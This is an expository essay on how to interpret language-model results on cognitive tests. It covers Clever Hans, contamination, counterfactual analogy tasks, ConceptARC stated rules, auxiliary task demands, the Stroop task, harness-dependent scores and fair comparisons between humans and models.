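The test's scoring rules are also written for human patients. The test gives up to six points for knowing the date and place, which a chatbot can't know unless somebody supplies them. It also adds a point for people with 12 years of education or less. That point would have brought ChatGPT 4 and Claude to 26, but there is no sensible way to decide whether they qualify for it.

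Impairment in an adult usually means the loss of an ability they once had. Dayan and colleagues found that "older" chatbots did worse, and they describe age in their abstract (reproduced in Language Log's *Age against the machine*) as "a key determinant of cognitive decline". But Gemini 1.0 is an earlier product than Gemini 1.5, and its low score isn't evidence that it ever did better. To look for decline, researchers would have to test the same chatbot twice, some time apart, and even then the company might have changed the model in between. *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools*, which gave chatbots tests of frontal lobe function, notes that only a "frozen" model would solve this problem.

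Dayan and colleagues also argued that the results challenge the assumption that AI will soon replace doctors. A score of 16 would be worrying in a human doctor because it could be a sign of a brain disease that affects everything the doctor does. A chatbot that has trouble with visual tasks may still diagnose patients well from written notes. The result is a good reason to test how well a chatbot interprets images before letting it read patients' scans, and a hospital could use scans for that test.

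Much of the press coverage took the diagnosis literally. HealthDay's *Chatbot "Brains" May Slow with Age* (2024) reported that AI programs "appear to develop cognitive impairment as they age". Scimex put "early dementia" in its headline, and The Star's *When AI chatbots show signs of potential dementia* (2025) opened by reassuring human doctors about their jobs. Live Science's headline, *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*, added that not everyone was entirely convinced. The idea was already in the BMJ Group press release (2024), which quoted the researchers' suggestion that neurologists may soon be treating "new, virtual patients".

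## Right answers for unintended reasons

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. He answered by tapping a hoof. He could do this even when his trainer was absent, and an investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907 by changing the conditions under which Hans answered.

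Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. A horse that could add should have answered correctly in both cases. Hans stopped tapping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners made these changes unintentionally, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

Giving Hans more sums would not have revealed that he was reading faces, because he would have kept getting them right. Pfungst needed conditions in which a horse that did this would behave differently from one that calculates.

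### Contamination, near-copies and shortcuts

A language model can also give right answers for reasons the test's makers did not intend. Three of Mitchell's reasons for distrusting a high score are of this kind: the training data may contain the test questions, the model may retrieve answers from near-copies, or it may use shortcuts based on accidental clues. A pupil uses such a shortcut by choosing the longest option in a multiple-choice test because it is usually correct.

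| Unintended reason | Control | Sign that the reason applies |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Unpublished questions of the same kind and difficulty | The score falls on the unpublished questions |
| Retrieval of near-copies | Questions that need the same procedure under unusual conditions | The score falls even though the model understands the new conditions |
| Shortcut | Questions on which the shortcut and the intended method give different answers | The model gives the shortcut's answer |

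A control for one unintended reason can miss the others. Unpublished questions, for example, can rule out memorized answers, but if the longest option is still correct, a model that always picks it will do just as well on them as on published questions.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) introduced the term "counterfactual tasks" for questions that keep the procedure but change the conditions, such as adding in base 9. Carrying works the same way as in ordinary addition, but 35 + 26 makes 62 instead of 61, and far fewer texts contain such sums. On most of the counterfactual tasks, GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance but worse than on the ordinary versions. The models' methods were therefore partly general and partly tied to familiar conditions.

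### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Researchers have argued since 2023 about what such controls show in tests of analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem and found that it matched or beat the average student at the University of California, Los Angeles, on most of them. They invented one kind, the Digit Matrices, for the study. Each is a three-by-three grid of digits with the last cell missing, and follows the same kinds of rules as Raven's Matrices. GPT-3 beat the students' average on every type of Digit Matrix, although the best student got them all right.

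Inventing the task ruled out contamination, but GPT-3 could still have used a shortcut or benefited from the format. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the Digit Matrices result from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B. Since they used the same problems, their replication shows that the result was not peculiar to GPT-3, but it doesn't show how either model got its answers.

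Most of the dispute has been about letter-string analogies, another of the four tasks. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, scrambled the alphabet to make the problems unfamiliar. The table shows one problem with the ordinary alphabet and one with the scrambled alphabet.

| Alphabet | Problem | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| a b c d e … z | a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| x y l k w b f z t n j r q, then a h v g m u o p d i c s e | b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ? | p d i s |

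The rule in both is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Someone who forgot about the scrambled alphabet would answer "p d i d" to the second problem. Hodel and West found that people still did well on such problems but GPT-3 did not.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the problems to 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, while GPT-3 averaged 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy hardly changed across alphabets, but the models' fell sharply. On the hardest problems, people averaged only 26% and the best model 20%, so there was little room for either to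 get worse.

They also altered the Digit Matrices and a set of problems in which the solver chooses which of two stories is the better analogy to a third. The last column of this table shows how many more percentage points GPT-4 lost than people did:

$$(\text{GPT-4}_{\text{original}} - \text{GPT-4}_{\text{altered}}) - (\text{people}_{\text{original}} - \text{people}_{\text{altered}}).$$

| Alteration | People | GPT-4 | Extra loss for GPT-4 |
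|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cell can be anywhere in the matrix | 71.5% → 77.1% | 81.0% → 47.7% | 39 points |
| Symbols instead of digits | 71.5% → 70.4% | 81.0% → 79.2% | 1 point |
| Correct story paraphrased | 78.3% → 69.9% | 86.1% → 72.2% | 5 points |

Moving the missing cell greatly lowered GPT-4's performance but not people's, while using symbols made almost no difference to either. The story result is too uncertain to interpret, because GPT-4 gave only 36 answers to each version and its 14-point drop has a standard error of about 9 points.

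GPT-4 could evidently parse the new layout of the matrices, since it located the missing cell correctly in all nine checks. But a language model continues text, and when the missing cell is in the bottom right corner, the answer is what comes next. The original format may therefore have suited GPT-4 unusually well, in which case its score of 81% overstated how well it could find the rules in general.

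A University of Amsterdam press release (2025) quotes Lewis and Mitchell as drawing a broader conclusion, that GPT models "often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". The evidence for this is mixed. If GPT-4 had relied on familiar digit sequences in the matrices, it should have done much worse with symbols.

### Did the altered problems test counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue in reply that the scrambled alphabet adds a second task. They say that solving the problems requires working out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

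One of their problems was "q a h v → q a h m; k w b f → ?". GPT-4 wrote code that converted the first two strings into the positions 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. The last number had gone up by two, so GPT-4 applied the same change to the third string and correctly answered "k w b t".

With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems, about as well as people. It got 67% right on problems with steps of one place in the alphabet and 50% on those with steps of two. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. Webb and colleagues also checked for contamination. GPT-4 with code did equally well on an alphabet they had just made up, and an older GPT-4 without code, whose training data ended before Hodel and West published their problems, did as badly as the newer one.

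Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They point out that solving the problem with b f z t requires knowing only which letter follows t, not that b is the sixth letter. They had also asked the models for the next letter in the altered alphabets, and GPT-4 was right every time.

This is a good objection for problems with one-place steps, although GPT-4 might easily find the next letter when asked directly and still lose track in a longer problem. The counting explanation is more plausible for two-place steps. When GPT-4 had to extend a sequence with a letter two places on, it got nine out of ten problems wrong even with code available. In those nine, it had not used the code to measure the step.

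Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length first. Some of the improvement may have come from that reasoning rather than from the ability to count. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have separated the two explanations.

The reply refutes the claim that GPT-4 could solve only analogies that resembled its training data. It doesn't show that difficulty with counting caused the earlier failures, or that GPT-4 without the help of code adapted to a new alphabet as well as people, who had no such help.

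All these models are now obsolete. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on 1,200 problems each, using Hodel and West's alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems with one-place steps and 97% of those with two-place steps. People in Webb and colleagues' study had averaged 51.5% on two-place steps. Kimi-K3 solved 91% and 85%, but GLM-5.3 solved only 59% and 30%.

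GPT-5.4's result shows that language models can now do analogies in a scrambled alphabet, at least in this one. But the alphabet and many of the problems had been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. Testing the models on a new alphabet, like the one that Webb and colleagues made up in 2024, would show how much any such exposure helped.

### Correct grids and unintended rules

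Altered problems show whether a model's success carries over to new conditions. Researchers can also ask the model what rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a simpler version of the ARC puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The 480 tasks cover 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below.

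Beger and colleagues asked three models for the finished grid and the rule, and compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study. They then judged whether each rule was the one the task's designers had intended. The table gives the results for models that received the grids as digits and could run code. The last four columns cover only the tasks where the grid was correct.

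| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

Mitchell, one of the researchers, puts the share of intended rules at about 70% for the models and 90% for people. The human figure excludes the 19% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to judge. Of the rest, 91% were as intended. Counting all the excluded rules as unintended would lower the figure to 74%, about the same as for o3 and Gemini, while counting them all as intended would raise it to 93%. People probably did use the intended rules more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

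In one task, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. Although the numbers were only codes for colours, this rule fitted the examples and gave the correct grid. If a row is coded 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If it is coded 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2 but Claude's still gives 5, so a second test row could have shown which rule Claude was using.

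People could not have used Claude's rule, because they saw colours instead of numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also use such shortcuts if they saw the grids as digits, but nobody has tested this. Their evidence is still a reason not to infer from a correct grid that a model has grasped the intended concept.

### What a stated rule can show

A stated rule is only partial evidence of how a model solved a task. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's own grid in 92–98% of the text tasks, whether or not the grid was correct. This makes it unlikely that the models invented rules unrelated to their answers. But the intended rule and a shortcut can produce the same grid, so a match can't show which one the model used. A model could also find the answer one way and then write down a different rule that fits it, as people sometimes do when they explain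 their choices.

The rules also changed between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, each model's rules fell into the same category (intended, unintended or incorrect) all three times on only 54–56% of the tasks. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves that task.

Changing the task gives evidence that does not depend on the model's explanation. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They conclude that training on ARC tasks had made the model too dependent on the usual digits. That is plausible, but GPT-5.2 may also read rows of punctuation less accurately. Checking whether it can copy such a grid accurately would help to rule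 this out.

Using more test grids for each task also makes a model less likely to pass by luck. In one ConceptARC task, only two outputs were plausible, so a model that had missed the concept would still be right about half the time. With ten independent grids, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 63% accuracy would solve all ten grids on only about 1% of tasks. If it either applied the right rule perfectly or got every grid in a task wrong, it would solve all ten on 63%. A model that rarely solves all ten could therefore be using a shortcut, or it could have found the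 right rule but sometimes misapplied it. People also make mistakes, and got only 73% of single grids right on the original tasks.

Researchers can also look for the rule inside the model. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' internal representations grouped tasks by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the tasks looked quite different. The grouping followed the 16 concepts much less closely. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), including Webb, identified a series of three computations that support abstract reasoning in language models. Both results are evidence against the idea that these models only retrieve near-copies, though neither shows that a particular correct answer came from the intended rule.

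### When is an altered question fair?

People should take the altered questions too. Paraphrasing the correct story lowered people's scores by 8 points, so more than half of GPT-4's 14-point drop could be due to the new version being harder. Without the human scores, the whole drop would have looked like a weakness of the model.

The altered question must also require the same ability as the original, and little else. Researchers can test an added step separately, as Lewis and Mitchell did by asking for the next letter. For problems with steps of two places, researchers could ask which letter comes two places later. If a model fails that check, its failure on the full problem is weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy.

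Scoring needs the same care, because an altered question can have more than one sensible answer. In Hodel and West's alphabet, x k l y w → x y l k w could mean "sort the letters" or "swap the second and fourth". Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives "j r q a h" and swapping gives "h a q r j". Webb and colleagues counted only sorting as correct, but found that 23 of the 50 wrong answers from GPT-4 with code followed a valid alternative rule. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share, 39%, among people's errors. Alternative rules may also explain some of the low scores in Long and colleagues' study, which accepted only the intended answer. Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% there on repairing a sequence with steps of two places, a type of problem on which all ten of GPT-4's errors had followed a valid alternative rule.

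Researchers should also report every alteration they tried. Just as a company can look for tests that its model passes, a critic can look for changes that make it fail. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly however they are worded, and a critic tries 20 alterations with 20 questions each. The chance that the model gets 12 or fewer right on any one alteration is about 3.2%. The chance that this happens at least once is

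$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^{20} \approx 48\%.$$

About half the time, then, the critic could report that a small change had cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 60% or less, even though none of the changes had any effect. Kosinski was objecting to this kind of selection when he complained that Ullman had picked the altered stories by hand. Lewis and Mitchell avoided this problem in their tests with the Digit Matrices by reporting both that moving the missing cell made a difference and that replacing digits with symbols made almost none.

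A model's defenders can also try different prompts and tools until the model passes. When GPT-4 with code declined to answer a problem because the pattern was too uncertain, Webb and colleagues reran it until it answered. They reported doing this, but not how often.

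## Does failing a test show that an ability is missing?

The psychologist Jean Piaget hid toys under a cloth while babies watched. Babies younger than about eight months usually did not try to find the toy, even when it was within reach. Piaget concluded that they lacked object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them.

But finding the toy takes more than knowing that it exists. The baby must also work out how to remove the cloth, make the right movements in the right order and remember what they are for. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published an experiment in which five-month-olds only had to look. A screen tipped backwards, hiding a box behind it, and then either stopped at the box or carried on through the space the box should have filled. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, as if they had expected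 the hidden box to stop the screen.

Psychologists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a particular test). A failure is strong evidence against competence only if test-takers who have the ability rarely fail. Suppose all babies without object permanence fail to search for a hidden object, but so do 80% of those who have it. A failure is then only $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as likely in a baby without object permanence as in one who has it, so it is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

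The looking experiment has not settled the question. Some critics think babies just prefer to watch a screen that moves further. Knowledge that appears only in looking may also be of limited use to a child. The psychologist Rachel Keen described in 2003 how two-year-olds who watch a ball roll behind a row of doors often open the wrong one, although they can see the top of the wall that stopped it. Whether they know where the ball is depends partly on whether knowing something includes being able to act on it.

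### Grammar that small models could not report

An auxiliary demand is anything a task requires besides the ability the tester wants to measure. Piaget's babies, for example, had to remove the cloth. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish such demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while presenting the same sums as word problems adds an auxiliary demand.

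Hu and Frank tested 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models had to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Hu and Frank compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two sentences, and also asked the model directly which sentence was more grammatical. The models generally scored higher when judged by the probabilities. When asked directly, models from the Pythia and OLMo families scored about 50%, no better than guessing. A researcher who had only asked the question could have wrongly concluded that these models lacked any grammatical ability.

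Hu and Frank expected extra demands to hurt weaker models most, as they seem to hurt younger children most. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the gap between the less and the more demanding method in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{less}}}{1-p_{\text{less}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{more}}}{1-p_{\text{more}}}.$$

A model that scores 80% with the less demanding method and 50% with the other has a gap of 1.39. A stronger model with scores of 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75. As expected, the gap tended to be smaller in larger models for grammar and for the Digit Matrices, and a similar measure gave the same result for predicting the last word of a passage. In a fourth task, which used trick questions, the trend was not statistically significant. Hu and Frank also tested copies of one model saved during training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier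 in training. So when a paper reports that an ability appears only in models above a certain size, the larger models may just be better at handling the test.

A less demanding test can also overstate a model's ability. In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although many people think of $3 first. Under the less demanding method, a model counted as right if it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3. The small models gave correct answers a slightly higher probability than intuitive ones, but they gave a much higher probability to unusual answers that were neither, so it would be odd to say they could solve the problem.

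Steele and colleagues found a larger effect in their stories about coloured cups. The base version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 9% on questions about what one character thinks another believes, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours. The instruction-tuned version of the same size scored 94%. The base model could also reach a top score when the prompt included an explicit scaffold, which suggests that it had some of the ability but did not use it unprompted. This result is weaker evidence of the ability if the scaffold supplied much of the reasoning.

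### Naming colours in long lists

In the Stroop task, introduced in 1935, people see colour words in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue letters, and have to name the ink colour. Adults read so automatically that they slow down and sometimes say the word instead. Psychologists use the task to measure executive control, in this case the ability to follow an instruction instead of a stronger habit.

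Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave this task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026. According to *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), each model received an image of one to 40 words and had to either read the words or name their colours. The table combines figures for lists of mismatched words from PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* and TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

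| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | – |
| 10 | 57% | – |
| 20 | 22% | 76% |
| 40 | 15% | 24% |

Dolan reports lower scores for the longest lists, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude, probably from lists that mixed matching and mismatched words. On those lists, accuracy for the mismatched words fell to nearly zero. With four colours, for example, guesses would be right a quarter of the time, so the models can't have been guessing and were instead reading the words.

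The control conditions make this failure much more informative than a low score alone. Word reading was near-perfect, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, so the models could make out the words and keep their place in the list. They also named the colours of rows of the letter X almost perfectly, so they could see the colours. They scored high on lists in which each word matched its colour too, although heise's *Stroop effect* reports a dip at 40 words. The models failed specifically when they had to name many colours and each word spelled out a different colour from the one it was printed in.

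In January 2025, the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten colour names in mismatched colours, without any instructions. It recognised the Stroop task and listed the words with their colours, but still got only seven of the ten right.

People score about 95% even in tests lasting up to an hour, according to TechRadar. In September 2025, Patel, Wang and Fan tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample. They found only slight improvements, except that GPT-5 solved the task perfectly when it wrote and ran code.

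### What the failure says about executive control

Patel, Wang and Fan conclude that transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, are fundamentally limited in resolving conflicts over long inputs. They attribute this to the lack of an explicit mechanism for executive control, and call adding one "crucial for achieving artificial general intelligence". They had been more cautious in the abstract for their March 2025 conference poster, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, writing only that such mechanisms "could be crucial".

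The experiments support the claim that these models could not reliably name colours in long mismatched lists. They don't show that the architecture was the cause, because the study varied the lists and not the architecture. The models' training or the way they process images could also be responsible. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, internally represented a word's identity more strongly than its ink colour. About 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink colour for scrambled, meaningless words, compared with roughly 20% for real colour words. If GPT-4o processes images similarly, the word may be represented more strongly than the colour before the model begins to write its answer.

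Processing images can't be the whole explanation, because models also have trouble with text versions of the task. In *CogBattery* (2026), models' accuracy fell from 93% on matching items to 56% on mismatched ones, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. Models gave the word instead of the colour 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. But among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess over people was only about 9 percentage points, and only four showed it. A limit that follows from the transformer architecture should not shrink this much as models get larger.

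Another *CogBattery* task, the go/no-go task, also measures the ability to hold back a response. The test-taker responds to one signal and does nothing when a different one appears. People wrongly responded 21% of the time, while the nine larger models never did. The comparison favours the models, because people make these mistakes largely under time pressure, which the text version leaves out. Still, the models' results are evidence against a general lack of executive control.

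Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect but drew the opposite conclusion in *Machine Psychophysics*. They gave 108 vision-language models three kinds of conflict task, including Stroop and flanker tasks, and harder "squared" versions. In the squared Stroop task, the answer options are also colour words in misleading colours. The models' results resembled those of people working with limited mental resources, and they concluded that a form of human-like executive function had emerged.

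The two sets of results are compatible, because Patel, Wang and Fan also found a human-like pattern on short lists, and the models' performance collapsed only as the lists grew. But neither pattern establishes the broader conclusion. A program that reads the word 10% of the time and names the colour otherwise will score 100% on matching items and 90% on mismatched ones. These scores are close to the human figures in *CogBattery*, even though the program has no control over which of the two it does.

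After the study came out, many Reddit commenters complained that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were out of date. The researchers responded by pointing to the September 2025 run, which shows that the problem outlasted those two models. But that run was small, and the models in it are no longer leading systems either, so we can't infer from it how the best models of late 2026 would do.

A person works through a list of 40 words one at a time, but a model receives the whole image before it starts to answer. The rows of X show that the model can find 40 colours in such an image, but not that it can match each colour to its word when the two suggest different answers. To test whether the crowded image causes the errors, researchers could show the model 40 images of one word each in a single conversation. If it still drifted into reading the words, the problem would be keeping to the instruction;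 otherwise, the crowded image would be the more likely cause.

Teker and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt greatly affects accuracy, even when the image shows a single word. Qwen2-VL-7B got 31.1% of the mismatched images right when told to ignore the word and name only the ink colour, but 60.0% when simply asked for the ink colour. They suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it. Across nine further prompts, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Qwen2-VL-7B is a small, old model, but a 15% score for GPT-4o would be much stronger evidence of a missing ability if it held across a similar range of prompts.

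Patel told Dolan that a model which writes code or reasons step by step is avoiding the task, like a person who blurs their vision to avoid reading the words. This is a good answer if the question is whether the model can suppress reading. But someone who wants to know whether an AI system will follow an instruction through a long document has no reason to forbid tools that the system will have when it is used.

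Step-by-step reasoning is also less clearly a form of cheating. People may well keep to a difficult instruction by silently repeating it to themselves, and psychologists don't usually discard their results for that. In the battery by de Langis and colleagues, reasoning brought one model's accuracy on the flanker task up to the human level. Critics who don't count that as control need to explain how it differs from what people do.

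Patel told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." He expects more training data to help with longer lists, but he would consider that a task-specific skill rather than general control. Neuroscience News nevertheless reported that the models "completely lack" sustained focus.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

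A set-up of this kind includes code around the model, often called a harness. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain that a harness can write the model's prompts, process its answers, call tools and track the state of a task. They define an agent of this type as the model plus its harness.

The two scores measure different things. The standard set-up compares Astra with other models under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% there, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), so it was ahead of Astra. Comparing Fable's 79% with Astra's 100% would put the models in the wrong order, because only Astra's score came from an adapted set-up.

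The adapted set-up shows what a system built on Astra can do with a harness that suits it. The 100% score is strong evidence that Astra's 70.3% wasn't due to a missing ability, unless the harness supplied what Astra lacked. Researchers could investigate this by giving the same harness to a weaker model. If that model also did very well, the harness would probably be supplying much of the ability the games require. They could also try Astra and its harness on games that the harness's developers had never seen. A company that wants to use Astra needs to know its score with the company's own software, which could be lower than either of the two scores above.

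Even with a fixed set-up, a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped in families of four. One task was to count the coffee mugs in a picture that had no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single attempt. Each succeeded at least once in four attempts on every family, but the average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success.

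Much of that fall could come from random slips, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that these models lack the ability. One success in four attempts can also be weak evidence that they have it, because picking randomly among four options each time gives at least one right answer about 68% of the time.

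The scores also don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the exam's makers kept only initial prompts that at least one of five models had failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with these tasks than with text. A model that fails a reasoning puzzle in picture form may therefore have misread the picture before it began reasoning.

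### Did people and models take the same test?

People in psychology experiments usually get instructions and a few practice rounds, and they are often paid. If a model gets only the test questions, its lower score may reflect these differences. Hu and Frank cite two earlier papers, by Chaz Firestone and Andrew Lampinen, on how to make such comparisons "species-fair".

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) proposes giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, or using different tasks that suit each but test the same ability. The second approach has cast doubt on whether one famous kind of failure shows that machines see differently from people. Image classifiers sometimes label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that a picture only looks a bit like a bus.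 When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice in 2019, people often picked the same label as the machine.

Lampinen's example concerns nested grammar. In "The keys that the man near the shelves holds are rusty", "holds" belongs with "man" and "are" belongs with "keys". Earlier research had found that people handled such sentences more reliably than language models, but the people had received instructions and training and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, which was much less training than the people had received, the models did better than the people. They also succeeded on sentences with deeper nesting than those in the human test. Lampinen then reanalysed the human data and found that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

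The examples may have taught the models the task, in which case they revealed nothing about what the models already knew. The same applies to the people, who may have learned the task during their training. A researcher who wants to know what test-takers can do without practice should remove it for both groups. Lampinen's result shows that the earlier conclusion depended on treating the groups differently, but it doesn't show which conditions are best.

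Perfectly equal conditions are often impossible. Offering a model ten dollars for accuracy is not the same as offering a student ten dollars, and no practice session can match the amount of text a model has read. Researchers can still report the instructions, examples, time, tools and rewards that each side had, and note which differences could have affected the result. In the Stroop study, for example, it matters whether the people behind the 95% figure saw lists of 40 words or one word at a time.

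Sometimes an AI fails a test because the answer key is flawed, and people would fail it too. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Lance Ying and others (2025) gave people items from ten AI benchmarks and found significant flaws in the tasks and labels. They also criticize many benchmarks for never checking their answers with people, or for ignoring disagreement between people.

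Suppose the answer key to a test of social understanding conflicts with what most people would say on 10% of the items. A model that always gives the majority's answer will score 90%, and a reader may take the missing 10% for a lack of social understanding. A similar problem arises when people disagree with each other. If a friend replies "Fine" to a late invitation, 60% of people might think she is annoyed and 40% might not. A key that accepts only "annoyed" would mark the 40% wrong, although they may understand social situations just as well. Giving the same items to ordinary people before using the test to judge a machine would reveal both problems.

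### When an excuse can be tested

The opposite mistake is to explain away every failure. A model's defender can always say that the prompt was confusing, the picture was too small or the answer format was unfamiliar. If no failure could count as evidence against the ability, the claim that the model has it can't be tested. Such an excuse is useful only if the defender names a particular demand and predicts what will happen when researchers test that demand separately or remove it.

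Simple arithmetic shows how much a demand could explain. Let $a$ be the probability that the model uses the ability correctly on a question, and $d$ the probability that it copes with everything else the question requires. If the two are independent and both are needed, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = a \times d.$$

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of picture puzzles and, in a separate check, describes 75% of the pictures accurately. Then $a = 0.60/0.75 = 0.80$, so poor vision explains half of the 40% it got wrong. If it had described every picture accurately, poor vision would explain none of its errors. In the Stroop study, GPT-4o could read long lists of words and name the colours of long rows of X almost perfectly, so $d$ is close to 1 for both demands and neither can explain its score of 15%.

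When researchers remove a demand from a test, they must not give away the answer. The added sentence that helped GPT-4 with transparent containers came close to stating what the character knew. One safeguard is a matching control that provides the same help but that a test-taker without the ability would still fail. If a step-by-step scaffold is supposed to remove only a memory problem, a model that doesn't understand false beliefs should still get the answer wrong with it.

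Researchers can also check whether an ability holds up when only the presentation changes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what, giving each problem in two equivalent forms. A model that has worked out the order should answer both correctly. On chains of length 4, GPT-4.1 got both forms right 97.0% of the time. On chains of length 1,024, it answered 73.1% of the questions correctly on average, but got both forms right only 56.8% of the time and exactly one form right 32.7% of the time. Because its performance depends so much on chain length, it is more useful to report the length at which it becomes unreliable than to conclude that it can or can't reason about order.

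Critics who treat a failure as proof of a missing ability should make a similar prediction. If Patel discounts success that comes from training on the Stroop task, he could say in advance which new conflict tasks a system with general control should pass. For example, a model could be asked to name a long series of animal pictures, each with the name of a different animal printed over it. If it succeeded without code or special training, that would be good evidence against the claim that transformers lack such control. If it could name the animals when the words were absent but read the words when they were present, that would extend the Stroop finding beyond colours.

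## Safeguards before, during and after testing

A prediction like the one about animal pictures is most useful if its author publishes it before anyone runs the test. "Model M understands other people" is too vague, because nobody can say which result would refute it. "M answers new false-belief stories as accurately as adults do" is better, because it would be wrong if adults scored 90% and M scored 70%.

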